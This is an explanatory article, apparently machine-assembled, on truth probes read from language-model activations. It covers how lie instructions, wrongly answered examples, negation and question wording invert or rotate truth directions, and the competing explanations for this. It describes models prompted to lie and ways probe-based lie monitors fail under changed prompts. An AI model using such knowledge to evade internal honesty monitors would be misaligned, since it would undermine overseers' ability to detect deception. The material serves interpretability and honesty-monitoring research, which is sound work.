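# How lie instructions, false examples and assigned roles change what truth probes read inside language models

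## Truth directions and how they are read from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The activations for each sentence can be treated as a point in space, with true sentences tending to lie on one side and false ones on the other. The direction from the false side to the true side is called a truth direction, and a truth probe is a simple classifier that measures how far along that direction a sentence lies.

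Researchers want truth probes mainly for cases where a model's output is unreliable, such as when the model states something that its activations represent as false. This use requires the truth direction to stay the same when the prompt changes, but often it doesn't. A probe that worked well on plain statements can lose accuracy, or even rank false statements above true ones, when the prompt tells the model to lie, includes wrongly answered examples or assigns the model a role. Researchers still disagree about why this happens.

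### From a sentence to a vector

A model given the statement "The city of Paris is in France." first splits it into tokens, which are words or word fragments. Here there is roughly one token for each word and one for the full stop. The model looks up a starting vector, or embedding, for each token, and each layer in turn revises these vectors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $\ell = 0$ for the embedding.

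Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and writes to. In each layer, several attention heads add information copied from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward block then adds an output computed from each position's vector separately. Most truth probes read the residual stream, but a probe can also read a single head. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Li and colleagues fitted one probe per head in 2023 and used the probes' accuracy to choose which heads to alter.

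A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "Paris is in France.", the activations at "Paris" can't reflect whether the statement is true, because the model has not yet processed "France". The full stop is a better place to read a truth signal because the whole sentence is available there and the token is the same in every sentence. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) removed the full stop, so that the last token was the answer word. Across six models, a truth score read from the embeddings, before the first layer, then averaged 0.534, where 0.5 is chance. With the full stop in place, the score at that stage was exactly 0.5. The difference is small, but it means that part of the "truth" signal at the answer word comes from the word itself.

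Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, arrived at the same position by experiment, using activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see what changes. Both of their prompts asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. One ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and the other with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. They copied one vector at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and found three clusters of vectors that pushed the verdict toward TRUE. The first was over the city name. The second was over the end of the statement and its punctuation. The third was at the very end of the prompt, where the vector already decodes to words like "true". They looked for a representation of truth in the second cluster.

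Which layer to probe is less settled. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers across models and datasets. Bao and colleagues pick the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the scatter within each group, which is layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) computed the same measure for nine tasks and found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks. They concluded that every layer has to be probed.

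### Probes, scores and angles

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. In the form that Poulis and colleagues use,

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\mu$ is the average activation in the training data, $w$ is the list of weights and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096. If $h - \mu = (2, 1, 0)$ and $w = (1, -0.5, 3)$, the sum is $2 - 0.5 + 0 = 1.5$, and the probe gives a probability of 0.82 that the statement is true. Training adjusts $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels (this is logistic regression), and the finished $w$ is the truth direction for that layer.

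A simpler way to get a direction, which requires no training, is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones.

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

If two true statements lie at $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and two false ones at $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,3)$, the means are $(2,1)$ and $(-1,2)$, and the difference-in-means direction is $(3,-1)$. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. They preferred it to logistic regression because a model may also represent some other feature along a direction that partly overlaps with truth. Logistic regression will then tilt its weights to cancel the interference, giving a direction that separates the data well but is no longer the one along which the model represents truth. The difference in means doesn't tilt, provided that the other feature varies independently of truth in the data.

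Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. The direction $(3,-1)$ has a cosine of 0.95 with $(1,0)$, 0 with the perpendicular direction $(1,3)$, and $-1$ with its opposite, $(-3,1)$. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so even a cosine of 0.4 means that two directions are substantially related.

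Studies of truth probes mostly measure performance by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Reversing the sign of every score changes it to 2/9, or 0.22. An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the probe separates true from false very well but scores false statements higher, while 0.5 means that it gives no usable signal. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUROC. If a new prompt moved every activation a fixed distance along the truth direction, a probe with a fixed cut-off could therefore become much less accurate while its AUROC stayed the same.

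### How researchers found truth directions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-no question and forms two versions, $x^+$ answered "Yes" and $x^-$ answered "No". It then searches for a direction whose probabilities minimise

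$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises that. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. On average across five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

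The same paper contains an early test of a misleading prompt. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. Most models shrugged this off, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like knowledge surviving underneath a corrupted answer, and it may be. There is a catch in the scoring, though. Contrast-consistent search finds an axis and leaves open which end is "true", and Burns and colleagues settled that by taking whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on each test set. Had the misleading examples swapped the two ends completely, the reported number would have been the same. (Label-free probes have other troubles, too, especially in models that generate text left to right.)

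In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used a supervised method. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a small non-linear network to classify statements from the activations for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy reached 71% with activations from the 20th of OPT-6.7b's 32 layers, and 83% with those from LLaMA2-7b's 16th layer. OPT-6.7b was about 54% accurate when asked directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt.

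They also guessed that models keep track of truth because it helps predict what comes next. For example, a text that has just claimed that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to correct the claim, whereas one that got it right will move on to other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer in which something like this happens. Its training data grouped true statements with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and then, with longer training, learned to separate true from false along a line, which lowered its prediction error.

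Marks and Tegmark made the strongest early case for a single linear truth direction. Working with the LLaMA-2 models, they used short, unambiguous statements and tested whether a direction found on one topic works on another. In the two larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Adding the direction to the activations of a false statement, or subtracting it from those of a true one, also changed whether the model then labelled the statement true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements just like true ones, the difference-in-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33, which suggests that a direction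 can classify statements very well and still be a poor match for what the model uses.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used classifiers given only the words to test whether such probes could be picking up wording alone. A word-only classifier trained on city statements and their negations scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, where the published probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99. Probes also do not create the direction themselves. Bao and colleagues' probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, but all scored 1.0 with the real weights.

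### Negation, the first known reversal

Early probes such as Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, which were trained on plain affirmative statements, failed on statements containing the word "not". In many cases, the probe reverses the ranking and scores false negated statements above true ones. Vicidomini took a truth direction from affirmative statements in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and got an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones.

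Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained this with two directions instead of one. They model the activation for statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P .$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation, $\tau_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p_i$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points toward truth in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points toward truth in affirmative statements and toward falsehood in negated ones.

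The inversion follows from a line of algebra. Among affirmative statements, the difference between true and false points along $t_G + t_P$, and a probe trained on them learns roughly that. Among negated statements the difference points along $t_G - t_P$. The dot product of the two is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2 ,$$

so the probe carries over to negated statements if $t_G$ is the longer vector and reverses if $t_P$ is. In Vicidomini's model the two differences had a cosine of $-0.415$, which puts it in the second case. The remedy is to train on both kinds of sentence: add the two differences and $t_P$ cancels, leaving $t_G$. That direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements that the affirmative one had turned upside down. In a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, *Social Priors* (2026) used the same estimator at layer 49 and obtained an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative and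 negated statements alike.

$t_P$ might represent close association between words, an idea Marks and Tegmark suggested before the two-direction model existed. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, which coincides with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish association from truth.

If that is right, association should come first and truth should take over as the model processes the sentence further. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern when they repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance in the activations and $t_G$ for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. From around layer 16 on, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share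 was shrinking. Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, while those from the middle layers generalized well. On this reading, the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage at layer 12. The 2023 work on LLaMA-2-13B had already found the same sequence. The directions separating true from false statements in the cities and negated cities datasets were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, then aligned.

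Model capability also seems to matter, though how much is hard to say. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations across six topics, requiring only an AUROC above 0.5 for success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But they probed only one layer per model, and for the 8B models that was layer 12 or 13, about where the two directions are evenly matched. Some of the apparent difference between models could therefore come from where the probed layer falls in the transition.

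Negating a statement can move the truth direction, and so can adding text around the statement, even just a request to judge whether it is correct.

### Statements a model reads and answers it gives

All the directions above concern finished statements that the model reads. Marks and Tegmark deliberately exclude cases where the model answers a question. They hold that "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value because it isn't a statement. They also exclude cases where a prompt asks for a wrong answer and the text places Paris in Egypt. That sentence is false, but they classify it as compliance with the prompt.

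Other research looks for directions that track whether the model's own answer is correct. These can be computed in the same way as truth directions, but the labels describe the model's answers instead of supplied statements. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), for example, computes its "correctness direction" as a difference of means over fifty labelled examples. There is some evidence that the signal is strongest in different layers. When Azaria and Mitchell tested 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, instead of statements they had supplied, the best layer shifted from the 20th to the 28th, and accuracy fell to 64%, or 71% after they tuned the classification threshold. They had no good explanation for the shift.

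In ordinary use, it hardly matters whether an answer is true, correct or the answer the prompt calls for. When a model is asked where Paris is and says France, its answer is all three. A probe trained only on exchanges like that could have learned to track any of these properties. When the model is told to answer wrongly, "Egypt" is false but is also the answer the prompt calls for, so the probe's score depends on which property it learned to track.

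## Changed belief, separate answer variable or rotated direction: what each predicts

A probe trained on honest exchanges scores "Paris is in France" as true. When the prompt tells the model to lie, the same probe may score that sentence as false. Researchers have three main explanations for this.

The simplest explanation is that the model's belief changed. "Belief" here means only a part of the activations that tracks truth. The part that stood for "this is true" now stands for "this is false", and no other part keeps the original value. Jayabahu (2026) argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a probe score below chance can't alone show that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, though people readily interpret it that way.

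Another explanation is that the model still represents the statement as true and separately represents the answer it has to give. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, call the internal assessment a judgment and the response a verdict. They ask whether a new instruction changes the judgment or only how the model expresses it. If a probe learned to read both during training, its output could reverse because the verdict changed, even though the judgment stayed the same.

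Finally, the truth direction may have rotated, so that the model still has a single truth signal but represents it along a different direction under the lying prompt. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) computed truth directions separately for honest and lying prompts, and found that the two start out roughly parallel but become nearly opposite in later layers.

### A model with two components

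The following model is a made-up illustration, with no data behind it. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. Let $c$ be $+1$ under an honest prompt and $-1$ under a lying prompt. The required answer is then $s = ct$. For "Paris is in France" under a lying prompt, $t = 1$ and $c = -1$, so $s = -1$ and the model has to answer "false". Suppose that the activation is

$$h = a\,t\,u + b\,s\,v,$$

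where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The number $a$ is the strength of the truth signal and $b$ is the strength of the answer signal. A lying prompt probably also shifts every activation by some fixed amount, but that shift cancels when one subtracts the false statements from the true ones.

Under the honest prompt $s = t$, so true statements lie at $au + bv$ and false ones at the opposite point. Under the lying prompt $s = -t$, so true statements lie at $au - bv$. The two truth directions are therefore $au + bv$ and $au - bv$ (up to a factor of 2), and the cosine between them is

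$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

This is the same algebra that explained the reversal on negated statements, with the lying prompt in place of the word "not". An honest-only probe learns the direction $au + bv$, which gives a true statement these scores:

| Truth $a$ | Answer $b$ | Cosine | Score, honest prompt | Score, lying prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
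| 1 | 3 | −0.8 | 10 | −8 |

In the last row, the probe is $(1, 3)$. The true statement lies at $(1, 3)$ under honesty, where it scores $1 + 9 = 10$, and at $(1, -3)$ under lying, where it scores $1 - 9 = -8$. False statements score $-10$ under honesty and $8$ under lying, so the probe's AUROC drops from 1 to 0. A probe along $u$ gives the true statement a score of 1 in every case, so the truth signal is as strong in the last row as in the first.

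The rows can also be read as three successive layers, with the answer signal growing as the model gets closer to producing its output. Although $u$ and $v$ stay fixed, the truth directions go from almost parallel to perpendicular to nearly opposite, the sequence that Yang and colleagues describe.

Marks and Tegmark suggested a similar mix of two features for pairs of datasets, and model size may affect the balance between the features. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons in LLaMA-2-13B, but in the same direction in LLaMA-2-70B.

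### Why the angle can't decide between rotation and an answer variable

The argument also works in reverse. Take any honest truth direction $p$ and lying truth direction $q$ of equal length, and define

$$g = \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{p-q}{2}.$$

Then $p = g + r$ and $q = g - r$, and the two parts are perpendicular because

$$g \cdot r = \frac{\|p\|^2 - \|q\|^2}{4} = 0 .$$

So any such pair of directions splits into a shared part and a part that changes sign, however the pair arose. If their lengths differ, one can first rescale both to length 1.

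The activation formula makes the same point. Since $s = ct$,

$$a\,t\,u + b\,s\,v = t\,(a\,u + c\,b\,v).$$

The left side describes two variables, truth and answer, on fixed directions, while the right side describes only truth, on a direction that depends on the prompt. Both sides are the same vector, so the angle between the class means cannot distinguish the two accounts, except at exact opposition (a cosine of $-1$), where $a = 0$ and the shared part disappears.

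In Vicidomini's results on negation, a shared truth direction classified negated statements well even though the angle between the affirmative and negated truth directions was large (cosine $-0.415$). If those two directions were equally long, the part that changes sign under negation was about 1.6 times the size of the shared part. The shared part can also be easy to miss. When Vicidomini ran a method that looks for the largest source of variation, without labels for which statements were negated, it returned a direction that had a cosine of 0.959 with the sign-changing direction and only 0.157 with the shared one.

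As the cosine approaches $-1$, the shared part becomes harder to find. Suppose individual statements scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe along $u$ then has an AUROC of 0.92 in the last row of the table above, but only 0.67 with truth directions of the same length and a cosine of $-0.98$. A researcher who failed to find a shared direction in the second case might have had too little data.

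Comparing the weights of two trained probes brings a further problem, because a probe can put large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary. Those weights have almost no effect on its scores but do change the angle. For example, the probes $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ have a cosine of $-0.92$. If the variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.0001 along the second, they nonetheless give almost identical scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the cosine with the data's covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

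$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

In the example this comes to 0.995. In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

### Evidence beyond the angle

One way to separate rotation from an answer variable is to use wrong answers that aren't simply the reverse of the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make particular mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. In the addition task, the Bob model has to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it must still reject sums that are wrong in other ways. If the truth direction has rotated in Bob's context, a probe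 trained on truthful contexts should score all wrong sums as true. If the reversal comes from an answer variable, the probe should score only the wrong sums with Bob's mistake as true.

The spread of individual statements can also help distinguish one signal from two, because a model's confidence varies from fact to fact. If there is only one signal, a statement that lies far out along the shared part should lie equally far out along the sign-changing part. Two separate variables could differ, for example when the model has low confidence about whether a statement is true but high confidence about which answer to give. Independent variation would therefore be good evidence against a single rotating signal. Correlated variation would be only weak evidence for one, because a model probably computes the required answer from the truth, which would make two separate variables correlate anyway.

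Yang and colleagues measure how far the lying direction departs from the honest direction, but the honest direction may also move. In the two-component model, a growing answer signal moves it from $(1, 0.2)$ to $(1, 3)$, and the cosine between these is only 0.50. If only the lying prompt causes the rotation, the honest direction should stay roughly the same across layers. Checking this requires comparing directions from different layers, which is reasonable only insofar as directions in the residual stream keep the same meaning from layer to layer.

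None of this is a causal test. Yang and colleagues transferred activations from lying runs into honest ones, and the answers and the truth direction changed together. They say this suggests a common cause but doesn't directly establish that rotation changes the answer.

### What a changed belief would look like

If the belief itself changed, no component would still track $t$ under the lying prompt. Both would follow $s$:

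$$h = s\,(a\,u + b\,v).$$

The honest and lying truth directions are now exact opposites. A probe refitted on lying prompts alone would still have perfect accuracy, because it could learn the reversed direction. Its accuracy therefore can't show whether the belief changed.

A mixed-context probe is a better test because it must use the same direction and cut-off for both kinds of prompt. Suppose a linear probe gives $au + bv$ a score of $m$, the prompt adds $e$ under honesty and $-e$ under lying, and the probe has a constant term $\beta$. True statements score $m + e + \beta$ under honesty and $-m - e + \beta$ under lying. Both scores must be positive and they sum to $2\beta$, so $\beta$ must be positive. False statements score $-m + e + \beta$ under honesty and $m - e + \beta$ under lying. Both must be negative and they also sum to $2\beta$, so $\beta$ must be negative. No linear probe can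 satisfy both conditions.

Jayabahu makes this argument in terms of exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Truth is an XOR of the prompt type and the required answer, and a linear probe can't compute an XOR from the two inputs alone. In Jayabahu's experiments, mixed-context probes succeeded where honest-only probes inverted, so something beyond those two inputs was linearly readable.

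A model that answers wrongly every time has to compute which answer is wrong, so it generally has to represent the truth at some layer. A changed belief would then have to overwrite the truth in a later layer. The exception is a model that recalls a falsehood directly, such as a popular myth.

However, a successful mixed-context probe doesn't prove that the model keeps a dedicated truth variable. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) found that language models make XORs linearly readable even when they have no apparent use for them. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities and their negations. At layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe detected almost perfectly whether the text either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. Truth can likewise be expressed as an XOR of the prompt type and the required answer, so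 a model that represents only those two might make truth readable as a by-product.

The by-product could equally be the required answer, which is the XOR of truth and prompt type. If a model represents both, a probe trained only on honest prompts will pick up their XOR. Marks works through the case where the XOR signal is as strong as the original signal and finds that the probe's accuracy falls to 50% when the other feature changes (the $a = b$ row of the table).

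A feature's strength may help to show whether the model uses it or it is only a by-product. In Marks's data, the "Alice" and "not" features lay along the third and first principal components (the directions of greatest variation), while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. The effect may also vary between models. A commenter who tried a similar XOR in another model got no more than 75% accuracy, compared with over 90% for each of the two features it combined.

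The general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues found could also be a combination of other features, as they accept in a reply under a summary post on *Truth Is Universal*, though it did carry over to new topics and realistic lies. Ying and colleagues also found a general direction, by training one probe on many kinds of truth and lying together. Steering along it slightly reduced Llama-3.1-8B's preference for correct answers. They suggest that training a probe this way may combine narrower directions that the model does use into a general one.

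### What the two-component model leaves out

The model assumes linear codes. Even in the changed-belief case, a nonlinear probe could recover the truth by multiplying $s$ by $c$, so the information may still be present when a linear mixed-context probe fails.

It also assumes that every statement changes in the same way. Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, but the model ignores the lie instruction on a quarter of the statements. The average answer signal for true statements is then $-1.5$ instead of $-3$, and the cosine is $-0.61$ instead of $-0.8$. Yang and colleagues avoid this mixture by dropping trials on which the model didn't follow the instruction. If instead the belief flips on a quarter of the statements, the lying truth direction becomes half as long but still points the same way. The cosine is 1, even though a frozen honest-only probe has an AUROC of only 0.75. Beliefs that weaken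 without flipping would also shorten the direction.

The model also doesn't explain where the truth signal comes from. In Jayabahu's main experiments, the prompt states the fact that the language model has to report or lie about. A probe that recovers this fact may be reading a copy of it from the prompt, which wouldn't show that the language model kept a belief of its own.

Finally, $s$ stands for the answer the prompt calls for, which may differ from the answer the model gives. When the model always complies, the two answers are identical, so an inverted probe could be following either. We can tell which one it follows only from examples where the model fails to give the required answer.

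### Observations that would favour each explanation

The entries for a changed belief assume that it changed on every statement.

| Observation | Changed belief | Separate answer variable | Rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between honest and lying truth directions | Exactly opposite | Any angle, wider as the answer signal grows | Any angle |
| Linear mixed-context probe | Fails | Works | Works, unless the directions are exactly opposite |
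| Frozen probe along the shared part, on new lying prompts | No shared part to use | Still works | Can fail if each prompt turns the direction differently |
| Honest-only probe on false statements that the model also has to call false | Follows the new belief | Scores them as false | Scores them as true after a turn of more than 90° |
| Honest truth direction in later layers | No particular change | Moves toward the answer signal | Stays roughly still |
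| Truth and answer signals across individual statements | Both follow the new belief | Can vary separately | Rise and fall together |

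## How question wording and added context move the truth direction without any lie

Besides changing the answer the model has to give, a lie instruction puts extra words before the statement, turns the statement into a question and often moves the position where the probe reads. Each of these changes can move a truth direction even when the model has no reason to say anything false. An experiment on lying therefore needs a baseline that measures these effects on their own.

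### Asking whether a statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues measured the effect of asking whether a statement is correct instead of presenting it alone. They gave four instruction-tuned models, two Llamas and two Gemmas with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, either a bare statement ("The city of Paris is in France.") or the same statement with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. They trained a separate probe for each format at every layer, always reading the last token. Some statements (single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts) needed only recall. Others needed counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany...") or arithmetic with one to three operations.

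In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth directions for bare statements and for statements preceded by a question were almost perpendicular on the recall tasks. On arithmetic and counting, the cosines between them were also low in early and middle layers but rose in the last ones. Asking the model to assess a statement changed the direction much more than rewording the question did. "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" and "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" produced probes that closely matched those from "Is the following correct?".

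The performance of a frozen probe from bare statements on questions varied by layer and task, even though the two directions are almost perpendicular. For single facts and negated facts, the AUROC dropped sharply at particular layers. The counting tasks showed a large gap at every layer. Arithmetic probes got worse but didn't collapse. Their largest drop came at layer 12, where the probe for one-operation sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65 even on its own format.

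In the two-component model, a probe can still work after such a large turn. Suppose that true statements lie at $(1, 0)$ in the bare format and at $(1, 5)$ in the question format, because the language model is now also preparing an answer, and that false statements lie at the opposite points. The cosine between the truth directions is only $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.20$. But a probe along $(1, 0)$ works equally well in both formats, giving true statements a score of 1 and false ones a score of $-1$. The angle alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a change of wording matters. Poulis and colleagues also used the ordinary cosine instead of the covariance-weighted one, which may exaggerate the turn.

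Asking for an assessment also helped some probes generalize. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the recall tasks in the bare format and 1.0 with the questions. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly in the bare format but reached 0.96 with the questions. A question about arithmetic helped less than the general ones. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in probes trained on counting tasks rather than arithmetic.

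The model may prepare the same kind of answer for a sum as for a city, and the probe may read that answer. The experiment can't confirm this because the true answer and the required answer were always the same, and Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the answers the models then generated. Still, a probe trained on honest questions may already contain an answer signal that a probe trained on bare statements lacks.

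### Which part of the question turns the direction

The two formats end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, and this difference alone could change the activations. Poulis and colleagues checked this and also varied the text around the statement.

| Before the statement | After the statement | Direction relative to the bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Large turn |
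| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Almost the same large turn |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | Stays close |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Turns, but less |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Turns, but less |

Punctuation hardly affects the truth direction, and the question alone has little effect if the probe still reads the end of the statement. The word "Answer" seems to cause much of the turn, since the direction turns even when the line before the statement is nonsense. It turns furthest when the prompt combines "Answer" with a request for an assessment. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the two control lines made each prompt as long as the one with the real question. With those control lines, transfer between tasks also stayed about where it was for bare statements, so the better transfer from arithmetic depends on the request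 to judge.

The position of the false statement matters in conversations, too. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding the same fixed phrase to the end of every conversation significantly improved transfer. A lie detector may therefore fail on a new format because it reads the model's activations at an unsuitable point in the text.

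A frozen probe can lose accuracy either because the truth direction has moved or because true and false statements have become harder to separate along any direction. Refitting the probe in the new format shows which happened. For the recall tasks, Poulis and colleagues' refitted probes still separated true from false with the questions in place, so the direction had moved. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) refitted probes on increasingly unfamiliar versions of the same statements and found that the separation deteriorated. An oddly worded lying prompt could move the direction or weaken the separation.

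### When a premise should change the score

The questions above add no information about Paris. Other context affects how likely a statement is to be true, and a good reasoner may then change their estimate just as the probe's score changes. Suppose a text states that December is not during the winter in New York, and then that New York's days are shortest in December. A reader who accepts the first sentence, perhaps as part of a counterfactual story, should find the second less likely. If the premise $Q$ is evidence about the hypothesis $H$, $P(H \mid Q)$ should differ from $P(H)$. A premise of random letters is not evidence about daylight, so the two probabilities should be equal, and any shift in the probe's score is an error.

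Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. Their main comparison covers difference in means, logistic regression and their own label-free method, which looks for a direction along which the activations for a claim and its denial are mirror images. They also ran contrast-consistent search, but it often failed to find a good direction. One dataset contained school science questions with supporting facts, and the other contained descriptions of pictures that the model couldn't see. Each premise appeared in a sentence that called it either "correct" or "incorrect".

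Let $p(h)$ be the probability the probe assigns to the hypothesis alone, $p(h; q^+)$ its probability after a premise labeled correct, and $p(h; q^-)$ its probability after the same premise labeled incorrect. The premise effect is $PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h)$. Each of the four error scores is an unwanted change divided by this effect. In the made-up example in the last column, a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone and 0.80 after a supporting premise, so $PE = 0.30$.

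| Score | Error it measures | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random letters in place of the premise change the score | $\lvert p(h;\tilde q) - p(h)\rvert / \lvert PE\rvert$ | 0.70 after random letters gives 0.67 |
| E2 | An unrelated premise changes the score | $\lvert p(h;q') - p(h)\rvert / \lvert PE\rvert$ | 0.60 after an unrelated premise gives 0.33 |
| E3 | Denying a premise moves the score the same way as asserting it | $\max\{(p(h;q^-) - p(h))/PE,\ 0\}$ | 0.55 after the denied premise gives 0.17 |
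| E4 | Asserting and denying a premise give different scores | $\lvert p(h;q^-) - p(h;q^+)\rvert / \lvert PE\rvert$ | 0.55 and 0.80 give 0.83 |

We shouldn't expect E3 and E4 both to be low, because they assume different kinds of belief. E3 suits a model that treats the context as true, which Schouten and colleagues call a conditional belief. E4 suits a model that uses its own estimate of whether the premise is true, regardless of what the text says about it, which they call a marginal belief. A prior belief would not depend on the context at all.

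The probes responded to relevant premises even when their training data contained none. On the science questions, the average probabilities from a logistic regression probe at layer 14 of Llama2-7b changed in the sensible direction when the text called the premises correct rather than incorrect. The average rose from 0.61 to 0.75 for hypotheses that followed from their premises and fell from 0.39 to 0.25 for hypotheses that the premises contradicted.

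However, the same probe had an E1 of 0.89 and an E2 of 0.85, so random letters and unrelated facts changed its output almost as much as relevant premises did. The scores use absolute values, so they count changes in both directions and don't show a consistent push toward "true" or "false". Training the probe on text with premises reduced the scores to 0.43 and 0.56, so some of the error comes from using a probe on a format it was never trained on. But the model's own probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect" had scores of 0.96 and 0.90, so the probe is probably not the only source of the error.

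An unrelated premise might matter because true statements may cluster together in text, as they do in Ravfogel and colleagues' training data. A false sentence about chemistry would then be weak evidence that the next sentence, about geography, is also false. The resulting shift could be a sensible guess about the text even if it is an error about the world. This can't easily explain the effect of random letters, which are neither true nor false. But the sentence around the letters still said "is correct" or "is incorrect", and those words might move the score by themselves.

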